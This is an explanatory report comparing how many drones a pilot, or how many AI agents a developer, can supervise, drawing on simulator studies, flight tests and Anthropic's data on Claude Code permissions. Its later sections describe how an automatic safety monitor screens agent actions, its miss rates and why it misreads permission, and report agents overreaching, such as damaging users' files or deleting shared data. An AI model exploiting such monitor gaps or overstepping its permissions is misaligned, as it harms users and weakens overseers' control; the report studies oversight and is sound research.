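| Peak during the first attack, in a typical run | 61 | 47 |
| Enemy aircraft that survived, out of four | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Missions in which all four enemies were destroyed | 18% | 0% |

The drones raised average workload by a quarter. In the typical run, workload went above 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. A radio call adds 6.6 points, so the first peak would have been about 54 without one. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the workload was manageable if someone else could handle some of the pilot's radio traffic.

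Among individual tasks, giving a high-level order scores 6.6 points for pilot effort and giving a low-level one scores 7.3, so high-level orders save effort mainly if the pilot can give fewer of them. Deciding whether to override a drone scores 11.2, more than giving any order.

However, these scores came from analysts, not from the pilots themselves. The model assumes that all pilots are equally skilled and that nothing unexpected happens. It also leaves out the physical stress of hard turns and some of the routine scanning of instruments and sky, which would probably have raised workload further. The model is based on only nine pilots, and running it 1,000 times does not make up for that.

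The combat results are even less conclusive. Every ATACM pilot had drones, so the lone fighter was only modeled, facing four enemies by itself. Four aircraft should do better than one. A comparison with four crewed fighters would have shown how good the drones were as wingmen.

### Four drones, alike or different

The Air Force Research Laboratory has also put current and retired fighter pilots in a simulator with four CCAs. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested whether one bad drone lowers a pilot's trust in the others. An unreliable aid had that effect in Keller and Rice's study of cockpit gauges. Thirteen pilots each flew six scenarios, four of which included a drone that made errors. The pilots had to report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target.

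The faulty drone added to the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. That is encouraging, but the pilots had been ordered to watch each drone for errors, and a pilot in combat may not have time to do that. Lyons warned against relying on a single small study.

The laboratory then used the same simulator to study whether a mixed team of drones is harder to direct than a uniform one. It reported preliminary results in 2025, when seven of a planned 16 pilots had taken part. Each pilot flew two missions of 60 to 90 minutes, directing four CCAs from a fighter. They had to pick the most suitable drone for each ground target and leave before an enemy interceptor arrived. In one mission, all four drones had full fuel and every type of weapon. In the other, they had limited fuel and specialised weapons, so the pilot had to keep track of what each could do.

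The pilots rated the two missions as about equally demanding. The estimated difference was 0.07, with a 95% credible interval from −0.09 to 0.21. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Because they had so few pilots, the researchers used a Bayesian method, which starts with an estimate from earlier data and updates it with new results. Their starting estimate came from Lyons's thirteen pilots, and Lyons had already found that mixing the drones made little difference. The method is sensible for studying a small profession, but it means the result is only partly new evidence. A data-entry error also gave the new pilots a five-point rating scale instead of the earlier seven-point one, so the researchers had to convert the scores.

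The uniform drones may not have stayed uniform either, since they used up fuel and weapons during the mission. A more basic limit is that every pilot had four drones in both missions, so the experiment can't show how much work four drones add compared with two or none.

### Checking a drone's target while flying

A pilot who has to approve every attack must be able to tell a good target from a bad one. The drones' recommendations in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator were sometimes wrong, and trust in them was generally higher when they were more accurate. Trust averaged 3.8 on the five-point scale in missions where the advice was good or started out good, and 2.4 in missions where it was bad or started out bad.

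Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission, so the first few recommendations seem to have mattered most. A pilot whose drones do well for ten minutes may keep trusting them after an enemy starts to deceive the drones' sensors. This result needs confirming, because the paper's text and one of its tables conflict about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. Half of the 28 participants were not pilots, and CAE, the training company where Scielzo and Lin work, paid for the study.

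*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested how well aircrew check information while flying. Forty French military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target and a reference point, with a sentence describing where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had ten seconds to decide whether the sentence was correct, and half of the sentences were wrong.

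At first, people made errors about half the time, no better than chance. Eighteen of them then practised for 45 minutes on an ordinary computer. The next day they made errors 25% of the time, compared with 43% for those who hadn't practised, and answered in about six seconds instead of seven and a half. Both groups reported a similar drop in workload on the questionnaire, even though their performance differed.

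The training worked well for its length, but it used the same kind of puzzle as the test. The 25% error rate is also still high. Suppose drones propose 100 targets and five are wrong. A pilot who misjudges a quarter of both good and bad proposals would stop about four of the five bad attacks, but would also reject about 24 of the 95 good ones. Commanders might accept that near a town, but over open sea they would be tempted to let the software decide.

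### Trust in an AI that flies the pilot's own jet

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, studied people's trust in AI during dogfights. DARPA's *ACE* lists the programme's aims as measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting people's trust in combat autonomy. AI was meant to fly the pilot's aircraft in a close fight while the pilot managed the wider battle.

An AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. Just over two years later, in December 2022, software from DARPA's ACE program flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulations but no major problems. The X-62A went on to fly dogfights against a crewed jet. The safety pilots never had to use their safety switch in these fights, according to DefenseScoop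 (2024), though Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials would not reveal how many the AI won.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. A pilot who came to trust the AI on one flight might find that it behaved noticeably differently on the next.

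Trust proved harder to measure. In live flights for *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots each did a mission-management task while monitoring an AI that was dogfighting in the pilot's own aircraft. The researchers recorded whether pilots switched the AI off, how much they looked across to check it, and how hard they were working. They could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the AI too much, too little or about right, because a pilot who seldom checks may be complacent or may have a good AI.

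A pilot's opinion of an AI can also depend on the opponent. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School took part in dogfights in which a human pilot followed an AI's directions. Ratings of how appropriately the AI behaved varied with how difficult the opponent was. A pilot who has seen an AI only in easy fights may therefore misjudge it in hard ones.

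*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which ACE partly funded, tested one remedy, an aid designed to help pilots divide their attention, during live flights in which an AI only appeared to be in control. With the aid, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The lower workload is welcome, but the rise in trust is as hard to interpret as it was in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

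Each of these studies involved a single AI. In Highland and colleagues' flights, the AI controlled the aircraft the pilot was sitting in, so the pilot could feel every turn. A pilot can't feel the movements of a drone wingman many miles away, and may have several wingmen.

### Flight tests with one or two drones per pilot

Fighter pilots have started directing real drones, but only a few at a time. In a 2025 test in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, a forerunner of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Control Semi-Autonomous Drones in ‘Crucial’ Test*. The F-15E's second crew member may have helped, so the F-16C is the better example of one person directing two drones.

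Crewed fighters first flew alongside the new CCAs in summer 2026 but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to one YFQ-44A. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the drone's software then performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight showed that the data link and the orders worked. Because it involved only one drone, it did not test whether a pilot could choose which of several drones to help first or remember what the others were doing.

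In November, CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range, using Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Drones that keep formation by themselves should need fewer orders, because a pilot can treat them as one group. But the flight tested the aircraft and their software, and a pilot's workload with such a group still needs measuring.

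The next test is Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that four CCAs left Nevada for it in early December. No results had appeared by 5 December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's experimental CCA unit expected the CCAs to play a small part. Bartlett hoped the exercise would build trust and wanted to check basics, such as whether the radio and the button for marking a target worked properly. The exercise will reveal more about drone-to-pilot ratios if the Air Force publishes how many drones each pilot directed and what the pilots missed while doing so.

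### From two drones per fighter to eight

The numbers of drones proposed per fighter have been well above the numbers flown. From 2022, Air Force leaders spoke of two to five, with two the most likely. The Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, recommended six or seven. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control eight. That claim was about the jet's equipment and does not establish how many drones its pilot could supervise. Eight is well above the four or five armed drones per person in the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues.

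Kunkel was also optimistic that month, saying in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* that the ratios were turning out "bigger than we thought" and that fairly simple software had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones very effectively. The exact numbers are classified. Kunkel based this on tests and simulations, and described flying the two CCA designs as a next step.

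General Cropsey sounded much less confident on 1 December 2026, warning that the Air Force could "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Cropsey wanted to make the mistakes in simulators before risking lives.

The two generals may both be right, because they were talking about different parts of the job. Kunkel argued that drones need little direction, while Cropsey worried about the information they send back. A pilot can send eight drones on patrol with the same single order as two, but eight return four times as much sensor data. Software can reduce this data to a few recommendations, but the pilot still needs time to check them. Cropsey was also speaking generally about overwhelmed operators, not about a particular CCA trial.

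In Andrews and colleagues' model, three drones added 8.5 points to the pilot's average workload. If every drone added the same amount, eight would bring the average to about 57, and a single radio call would push it past 60. This estimate is rough. Workload might rise more slowly, especially if one order can serve a whole group, but the model also left out several things that make real missions harder.

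According to the published evidence, pilots have flown with two drones each and have tried three or four in simulators. Any case for eight drones per pilot rests on company claims and classified results.

### Directing the drones from outside the cockpit

Someone other than the pilot can direct the drones. In 2024, CSIS suggested choosing the supervisor according to the mission, and used a fictional war to show how.

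| Mission | Who directs the drones | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seek out enemy fighters or air defences | The pilot leading the flight | The situation changes quickly |
| Defend an area against aircraft and missiles | A commander on the ground or in a radar aircraft | The drones must work with missile batteries and ships |
| Attack supply lines | A command centre | Planners choose targets in advance and coordinate many weapons |
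| Search an area for moving targets | The pilot leading the flight | Nobody knows beforehand what will turn up |
| Support troops in battle | A controller on the ground with the troops | The controller knows where the troops are |

A command centre sees more of the war than any single pilot and has more people to share the work, but it may want the drones for something else. In one CSIS example, enemy fighters threaten an important aircraft hundreds of miles away, and the command centre sends the drones to protect it. The F-35s that had been flying with the drones carry on at greater risk. Their pilots would have fewer drones to supervise but would have to change their own plan mid-flight.

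The other drawback of control from a command centre is distance. Kunkel argued that an enemy is less likely to cut a drone's link to a person in a nearby aircraft, which favours control from the cockpit. The command centre could assign drones and leave pilots to direct them once they arrive, but this would require handovers. Some of the Apache gunners in Durbin and Hicks's study asked for control of a drone and then didn't take it, and a jet pilot in combat could easily do the same.

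CSIS based these options on military history and invented scenarios, without measuring anyone's workload. It recommended testing them in war games and exercises.

### Several people for each drone in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the war with the most experience of drones, people outnumber the drones they operate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people for one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Each drone has its own pilot. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

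Both sides accept this because the drones are useful enough to justify it. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month, of around 400 types. Most still depend on a continuous link to a person, and many fall or drift off course when jamming breaks that link. Ukraine now routinely uses software that recognises targets or helps with navigation, which makes the pilot's job easier but doesn't replace the pilot.

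Delta, Ukraine's best-known software for managing drones, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps keep drones out of one another's way. This lets many crews work in the same area, but each crew still has to fly its drone.

Swarm software is meant to reduce the crew. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer told *The Wall Street Journal* about using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The drones set the timing of strikes among themselves. The officer said the job took three people instead of nine, which would mean one person per drone instead of three. That is a large reduction, but still far from one person directing several drones. The figure is also a user's estimate, not a trial result.

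Russia may have gone further with a drone called the V2U, but CSIS is inconsistent about how far. It says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard for a crew to operate more drones than it has people. Suppose *n* drones need *n* pilots plus a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. One drone then takes four people and three drones take six. If software lets one pilot direct the whole group, the crew is always four. That saves two people with three drones, though there are still more people than drones. With ten drones it saves nine, but the engineer then has ten drones to arm, and the commander may have ten targets to judge at once.

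CCAs also need ground crews to refuel and prepare them. Air Data News reports that the Air Force has tested how small teams could operate the drones, which Anduril says should reduce the number of people needed. A ratio of eight drones to one pilot does not include these people.

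## People supervising many AI agents (2025 to 2026)

Some software developers already direct more agents at once than fighter pilots have directed drones in flight. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, eight of whom usually ran three agents at a time. A coding agent can read a program's files, change them, run commands and test the result. Much of the research on supervising AI agents concerns coding, and some of the largest datasets come from companies that sell the agents.

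### One software task, from splitting to review

Long and colleagues illustrate the work with an imaginary developer who has five jobs. Three are improvements to a customer support website: dividing a long list of requests into pages, exporting the list to a file, and showing a better message when the list is empty. The other two are making a separate data import program try again after a failed import, and writing tests for that behaviour.

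The developer starts by splitting the work. The paging and export jobs change the same file, so two agents doing them at once could overwrite each other's changes. The tests depend on how often the import program retries, so an agent has to build that part first. With three agents the work takes two rounds, and a fourth agent would not reduce the number of rounds. Of the 14 developers interviewed, 11 divided tasks so that agents would not interfere with one another's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

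Next, the developer decides what the agents may do without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers manual approval (management by consent) and "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions. The table shows how the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* apply to the website.

| Action | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the website's files | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
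| Edit a file inside the project | Asks the developer | Goes ahead, because the developer can undo it |
| Tidy the code's layout, with standing permission | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run any Python program, with standing permission | Goes ahead | The second model checks it |
| Run a command without standing permission | Asks the developer | The second model checks it |

Agents also ask questions that aren't about permission. In Long and colleagues' example, the agent working on the import program asks whether to abandon the import or skip a record when the retries run out. Only someone who knows what the program is for can answer that. If the developer is absorbed in the website, the agent sits idle, like the unnoticed aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. The interviewed developers missed errors and requests for clarification more consistently than any other signals.

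The developer could instead give the whole job to one agent that hands parts of it to others. This saves writing separate instructions, but the other agents then take orders from an agent rather than from the developer. Suppose the coordinating agent orders another to delete real support requests to test the message shown when the list is empty. Software that checked only the second agent would find an order that appeared to be authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the order when the coordinating agent gives it, and can refuse it. When the second agent returns its work, the software checks everything that agent did, but can only attach a warning.

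Finally, the developer reviews the result. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 74% said they checked agents' changes themselves, 67% said they read the logs or the agent's reasoning, and 39% said they used another tool or agent to check the work.

People can check an agent's work and still miss its faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people who ran tests and inspected agents' output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In the import example, an agent that misunderstood the retry limit might write tests that confirm its mistake.

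A good supervisor also prepares for the next task. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers and used their observations to revise Thomas Sheridan's older five-stage account of supervisory control (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn). Their version has separate stages for waiting, reviewing, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. When updating instructions, a developer who keeps correcting the same mistake can write the correction into a file for later agents.

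### Approvals, standing permissions and interruptions

The largest dataset on how people and agents divide decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. An AI model attributed each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with five in sessions where the person seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 where the person seemed to be an expert. People who know more about a task therefore delegate more of it per instruction.

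Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan gives them a real choice while changing course is still easy, whereas a request to run one command interrupts work they have already agreed to.

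Many users avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing permission for commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

As people gain experience, they seem to move from consent (approving each action) towards exception (stepping in only when needed). The Decoder reports that in a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the share passed 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. People who approve every step have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next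 request.

The trend may overstate how much trust grows. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that Claude Code then required manual approval unless the user changed the settings, so some people may have taken a while to set it up the way they wanted. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have liked delegating from the start.

Most individual agent actions are low-stakes. Latent Space reports that in Anthropic's study, people appeared to be involved in about 73% of agent actions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

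Salerno and colleagues asked people how they handle agents' requests for approval. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never let an agent run commands with full administrator rights.

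Even a careful reader may also learn little from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear, such as one to run a setup script that could contain anything. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

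### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic tested reviewers' attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each worked on a coding task and received the usual requests for permission. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the testers didn't know that the altered request was the point of the study.

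143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks much like complacency, since the earlier requests had all been safe.

The people's reviews also added almost nothing to auto mode, which missed only six of the 143 commands they refused. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

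These figures come from Anthropic, which makes auto mode. The test probably made people look worse than they are, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits an automatic check. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's staff wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

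Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Scales and rules for granting authority

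One way to set how much an agent may do is to assign it a level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues, whose scale Park and colleagues cite, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level roughly matches management by consent, and the observer level management by exception. Such a scale makes products easy to compare, but, like the ten levels of automation, it assigns a single level to an agent whose tasks may need different ones. For example, an agent fixing a website may need the user to observe its edits but approve anything that touches customers' data.

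Rules based on consequences avoid this by tying authority to the action. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block four broad kinds of action: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Reversibility matters throughout, so an agent may edit project files, which the developer can restore, but may not delete files from shared storage on a vague instruction to tidy up.

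Someone still has to judge which actions are risky, and people disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that letting people write their own rules, which might settle such disagreements, gave worse protection. In this independently funded study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the ten that an AI model had picked out. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money,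 sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model picks actions to ask about | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Perhaps setting rules had already made them feel protected. The comparison isn't perfect, because Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group alone. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, since a traveller may welcome an unrequested offer of insurance.

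The middle column matters most for automatic screening because the model picked out all seven unrequested actions, but people still let 46% of them through. Sending only risky actions to a person works only if the person judges them well.

Anthropic's experiment suggests the same problem on a larger scale. If auto mode had asked the testers about the commands it caught instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as before, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053. People might pay more attention if requests were rare, but in Yan's study, cutting them from 18 to 10 brought no visible gain.

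Auto mode therefore blocks suspicious actions without asking the person first. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something it should block. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one rechecks what it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of the 52 overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the person.

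In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Judging what a request authorises is hard for people too, so there is a good case for approving a specific plan before the work starts.

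Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most personal and team plans in August 2026, so older approval data may be a poor guide to what supervisors do now. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that the main alternative to constant permission requests is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

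### How many agents one person can run

The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews mostly ran two to four agents at once. Each developer's maximum on their own screens ranged from three to eight, and one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 agents on remote servers. These figures describe the developers' habits and do not measure how well they supervised the agents.

The same researchers then tested a dashboard that plans the work, shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need help. Sixteen Microsoft staff, most of them fairly new to running several agents, had 20 minutes to complete six small jobs, once with the dashboard and once without. With it, they ran 3.25 agents at their busiest instead of 2.31, and finished 5.7 jobs instead of 4.2. They rated themselves far better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them, but did not feel significantly more in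 control or more successful at redirecting agents.

This experiment can't give a fan-out for AI agents because people chose how many to run and did not have to review the code. A proper test would assign people different numbers of agents and count the defects they let through. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee, without excessive fatigue or too many errors, as an open question.

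Reading speed is one limit on how much agent-written code a person can check. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Ten minutes of continuous writing by one agent would therefore take at least 35 minutes to read. Anyone who supervises three such agents must rely on tests, summaries or other agents to check most of the code.

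Studies of those substitutes are also narrow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check records of an agent's work, but used only one agent system and staff from one large technology company.

### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports the best-known figures on fatigue, from a survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on using AI, and the University of California, Riverside. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said that using or overseeing it beyond their capacity had mentally fatigued them. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that those using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the share as 18% in software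 development and 26% in marketing.

Workers who oversaw AI tools a lot reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did so little, according to Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*. Those with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors. The survey can't establish that AI caused any of this, because people with demanding jobs may both use more AI and make more mistakes.

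BGR's *New Study Shows What AI Is Really Doing To Your Brain* reports that workers' self-rated productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with a fourth. This doesn't establish a fan-out of three for office workers, even though three was also the usual number of agents in Long and colleagues' interviews. One tool can run many agents, and four tools may tire people because each works differently. The findings are a reason to measure fatigue in people who supervise agents all day.

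*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that employers plant known errors in agents' work to see whether supervisors still catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI to keep up their skills. It also proposes that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. Planted errors measure attention and restore some of it, but an employer would have to make sure that missed ones never reach customers.

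### The 950-agent run

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. The company's scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction", according to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026). Bassi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers prompted the agents, which then made the discovery mostly on their own.

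The phrase "high-level direction" doesn't show how often anyone checked on or redirected the agents during those 21 hours. Without a log of what the scientists did, the run is poor evidence about how many agents a person can supervise.

It does show that people can't supervise each agent individually on this scale. One minute of attention for each of 950 agents would take a single person nearly 16 hours. People have to concentrate on the question at the start and the results at the end.

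Anthropic organised another long run in a similar way. In its *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose target molecules and asked Claude to design proteins that would bind to them. One arrangement used a separate session for each target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company then left the models to work alone, in one case for 48 hours.

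Anthropic's *Long-running Claude* recommends preparing long runs with a progress file, where the agent records what it has tried and what failed, and a test it can use to check its own work. A supervisor who returns after a day can read the file instead of the full record. The test is harder to provide when nobody knows the answer in advance. Anthropic's agents found their enzyme system in under a day, but when the company announced the discovery, its scientists still did not know what the system does.

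## Which findings carry over from vehicles to AI agents

A finding about drones applies to AI agents only if its cause is also present when people supervise agents. Many of the causes lie in the human supervisor, whose attention is just as limited at a desk as in a cockpit.

| Finding with vehicles | Cause | Present with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles waited mostly because nobody had noticed they needed help | One person can attend to one problem at a time | Yes, since developers often miss agents' questions |
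| People stopped catching the failures of steady automation | Long runs of good results, with other work to do | Yes, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| People judged several aids as if they were one | Judging each separately takes many checks | Probably, since an agent's work takes longer to check than a gauge |
| Plays saved effort unless they didn't fit | Someone had worked out the task in advance | Partly, since agents can plan unfamiliar tasks but may misread them |
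| The number of vehicles was a poor guide to workload | Workload depends on how often each one needs help | Probably, though reviews add work even when nothing goes wrong |
| Breakdowns caused the worst overload | Many demands arrived together | Yes, if agents share a model or a server |
| Explanations helped people who knew something the software didn't | They could compare the reasoning with their own information | Yes, if the explanation matches what the agent did |

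Waiting is usually less dangerous for an agent than for a drone in flight. A coding agent that stops to ask a question only loses time, and the supervisor can answer several of them one by one. But an agent that has misread its instructions and is deleting customer records can't safely be left running for even a minute.

Varying trust by task matters at least as much with AI agents as with vehicles. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher who judged the agents by how well they checked training runs would trust their inference code far too much.

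### Seven agents, or five

Suppose an agent can work alone for 60 minutes (its neglect time), and the supervisor then needs 10 minutes to review the result and set the next task. The fan-out formula gives:

FO = 60/10 + 1 = 7

If each review also involves five minutes of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell's version of the formula gives:

FO = 60/(10 + 5) + 1 = 5

The lower figure is right only if the supervisor spends the extra minutes working out which agent needs what. Time an agent spends waiting in the queue reduces output but doesn't take up the supervisor's attention.

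OpenAI's researchers may already be close to this limit. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours a day on reviews would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, and one who spent two hours would have less than three minutes. Running time doesn't show how much of the work anyone checked, and some agents may have repeated simple jobs that needed little checking.

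### Longer runs and longer reviews

Agents can now take on much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

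If an agent worked alone for 27 hours and still needed only ten minutes of review, fan-out would be 163. That might be realistic where an automatic test can determine whether the answer is right. Without such a test, review takes longer the more work the agent has done.

Suppose a review takes four minutes plus a tenth of the running time. An hour-long run still takes ten minutes to review, so fan-out is still seven. An eight-hour run takes 52 minutes to review, which gives a fan-out of 10.2, and a 27-hour run takes 166 minutes, which gives 10.8. Fan-out never reaches 11, however long the run, because the review always takes more than a tenth of the running time.

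Even this is too generous, because it treats a time horizon as a neglect time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that a time horizon measures how long people take to do a task, and an agent may be much faster. If an agent finishes a 27-hour task in three hours, the supervisor still has 27 hours' worth of work to check. With the same 166-minute review, fan-out is 180/166 + 1, or about two. Making agents faster can therefore reduce the number one person can supervise, even though the agents get more work done.

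A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. If the risk of a mistake that ruins the task were the same in every hour, a model that succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of 8.7-hour tasks and 95% of two-hour tasks. Real tasks don't follow this pattern exactly. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

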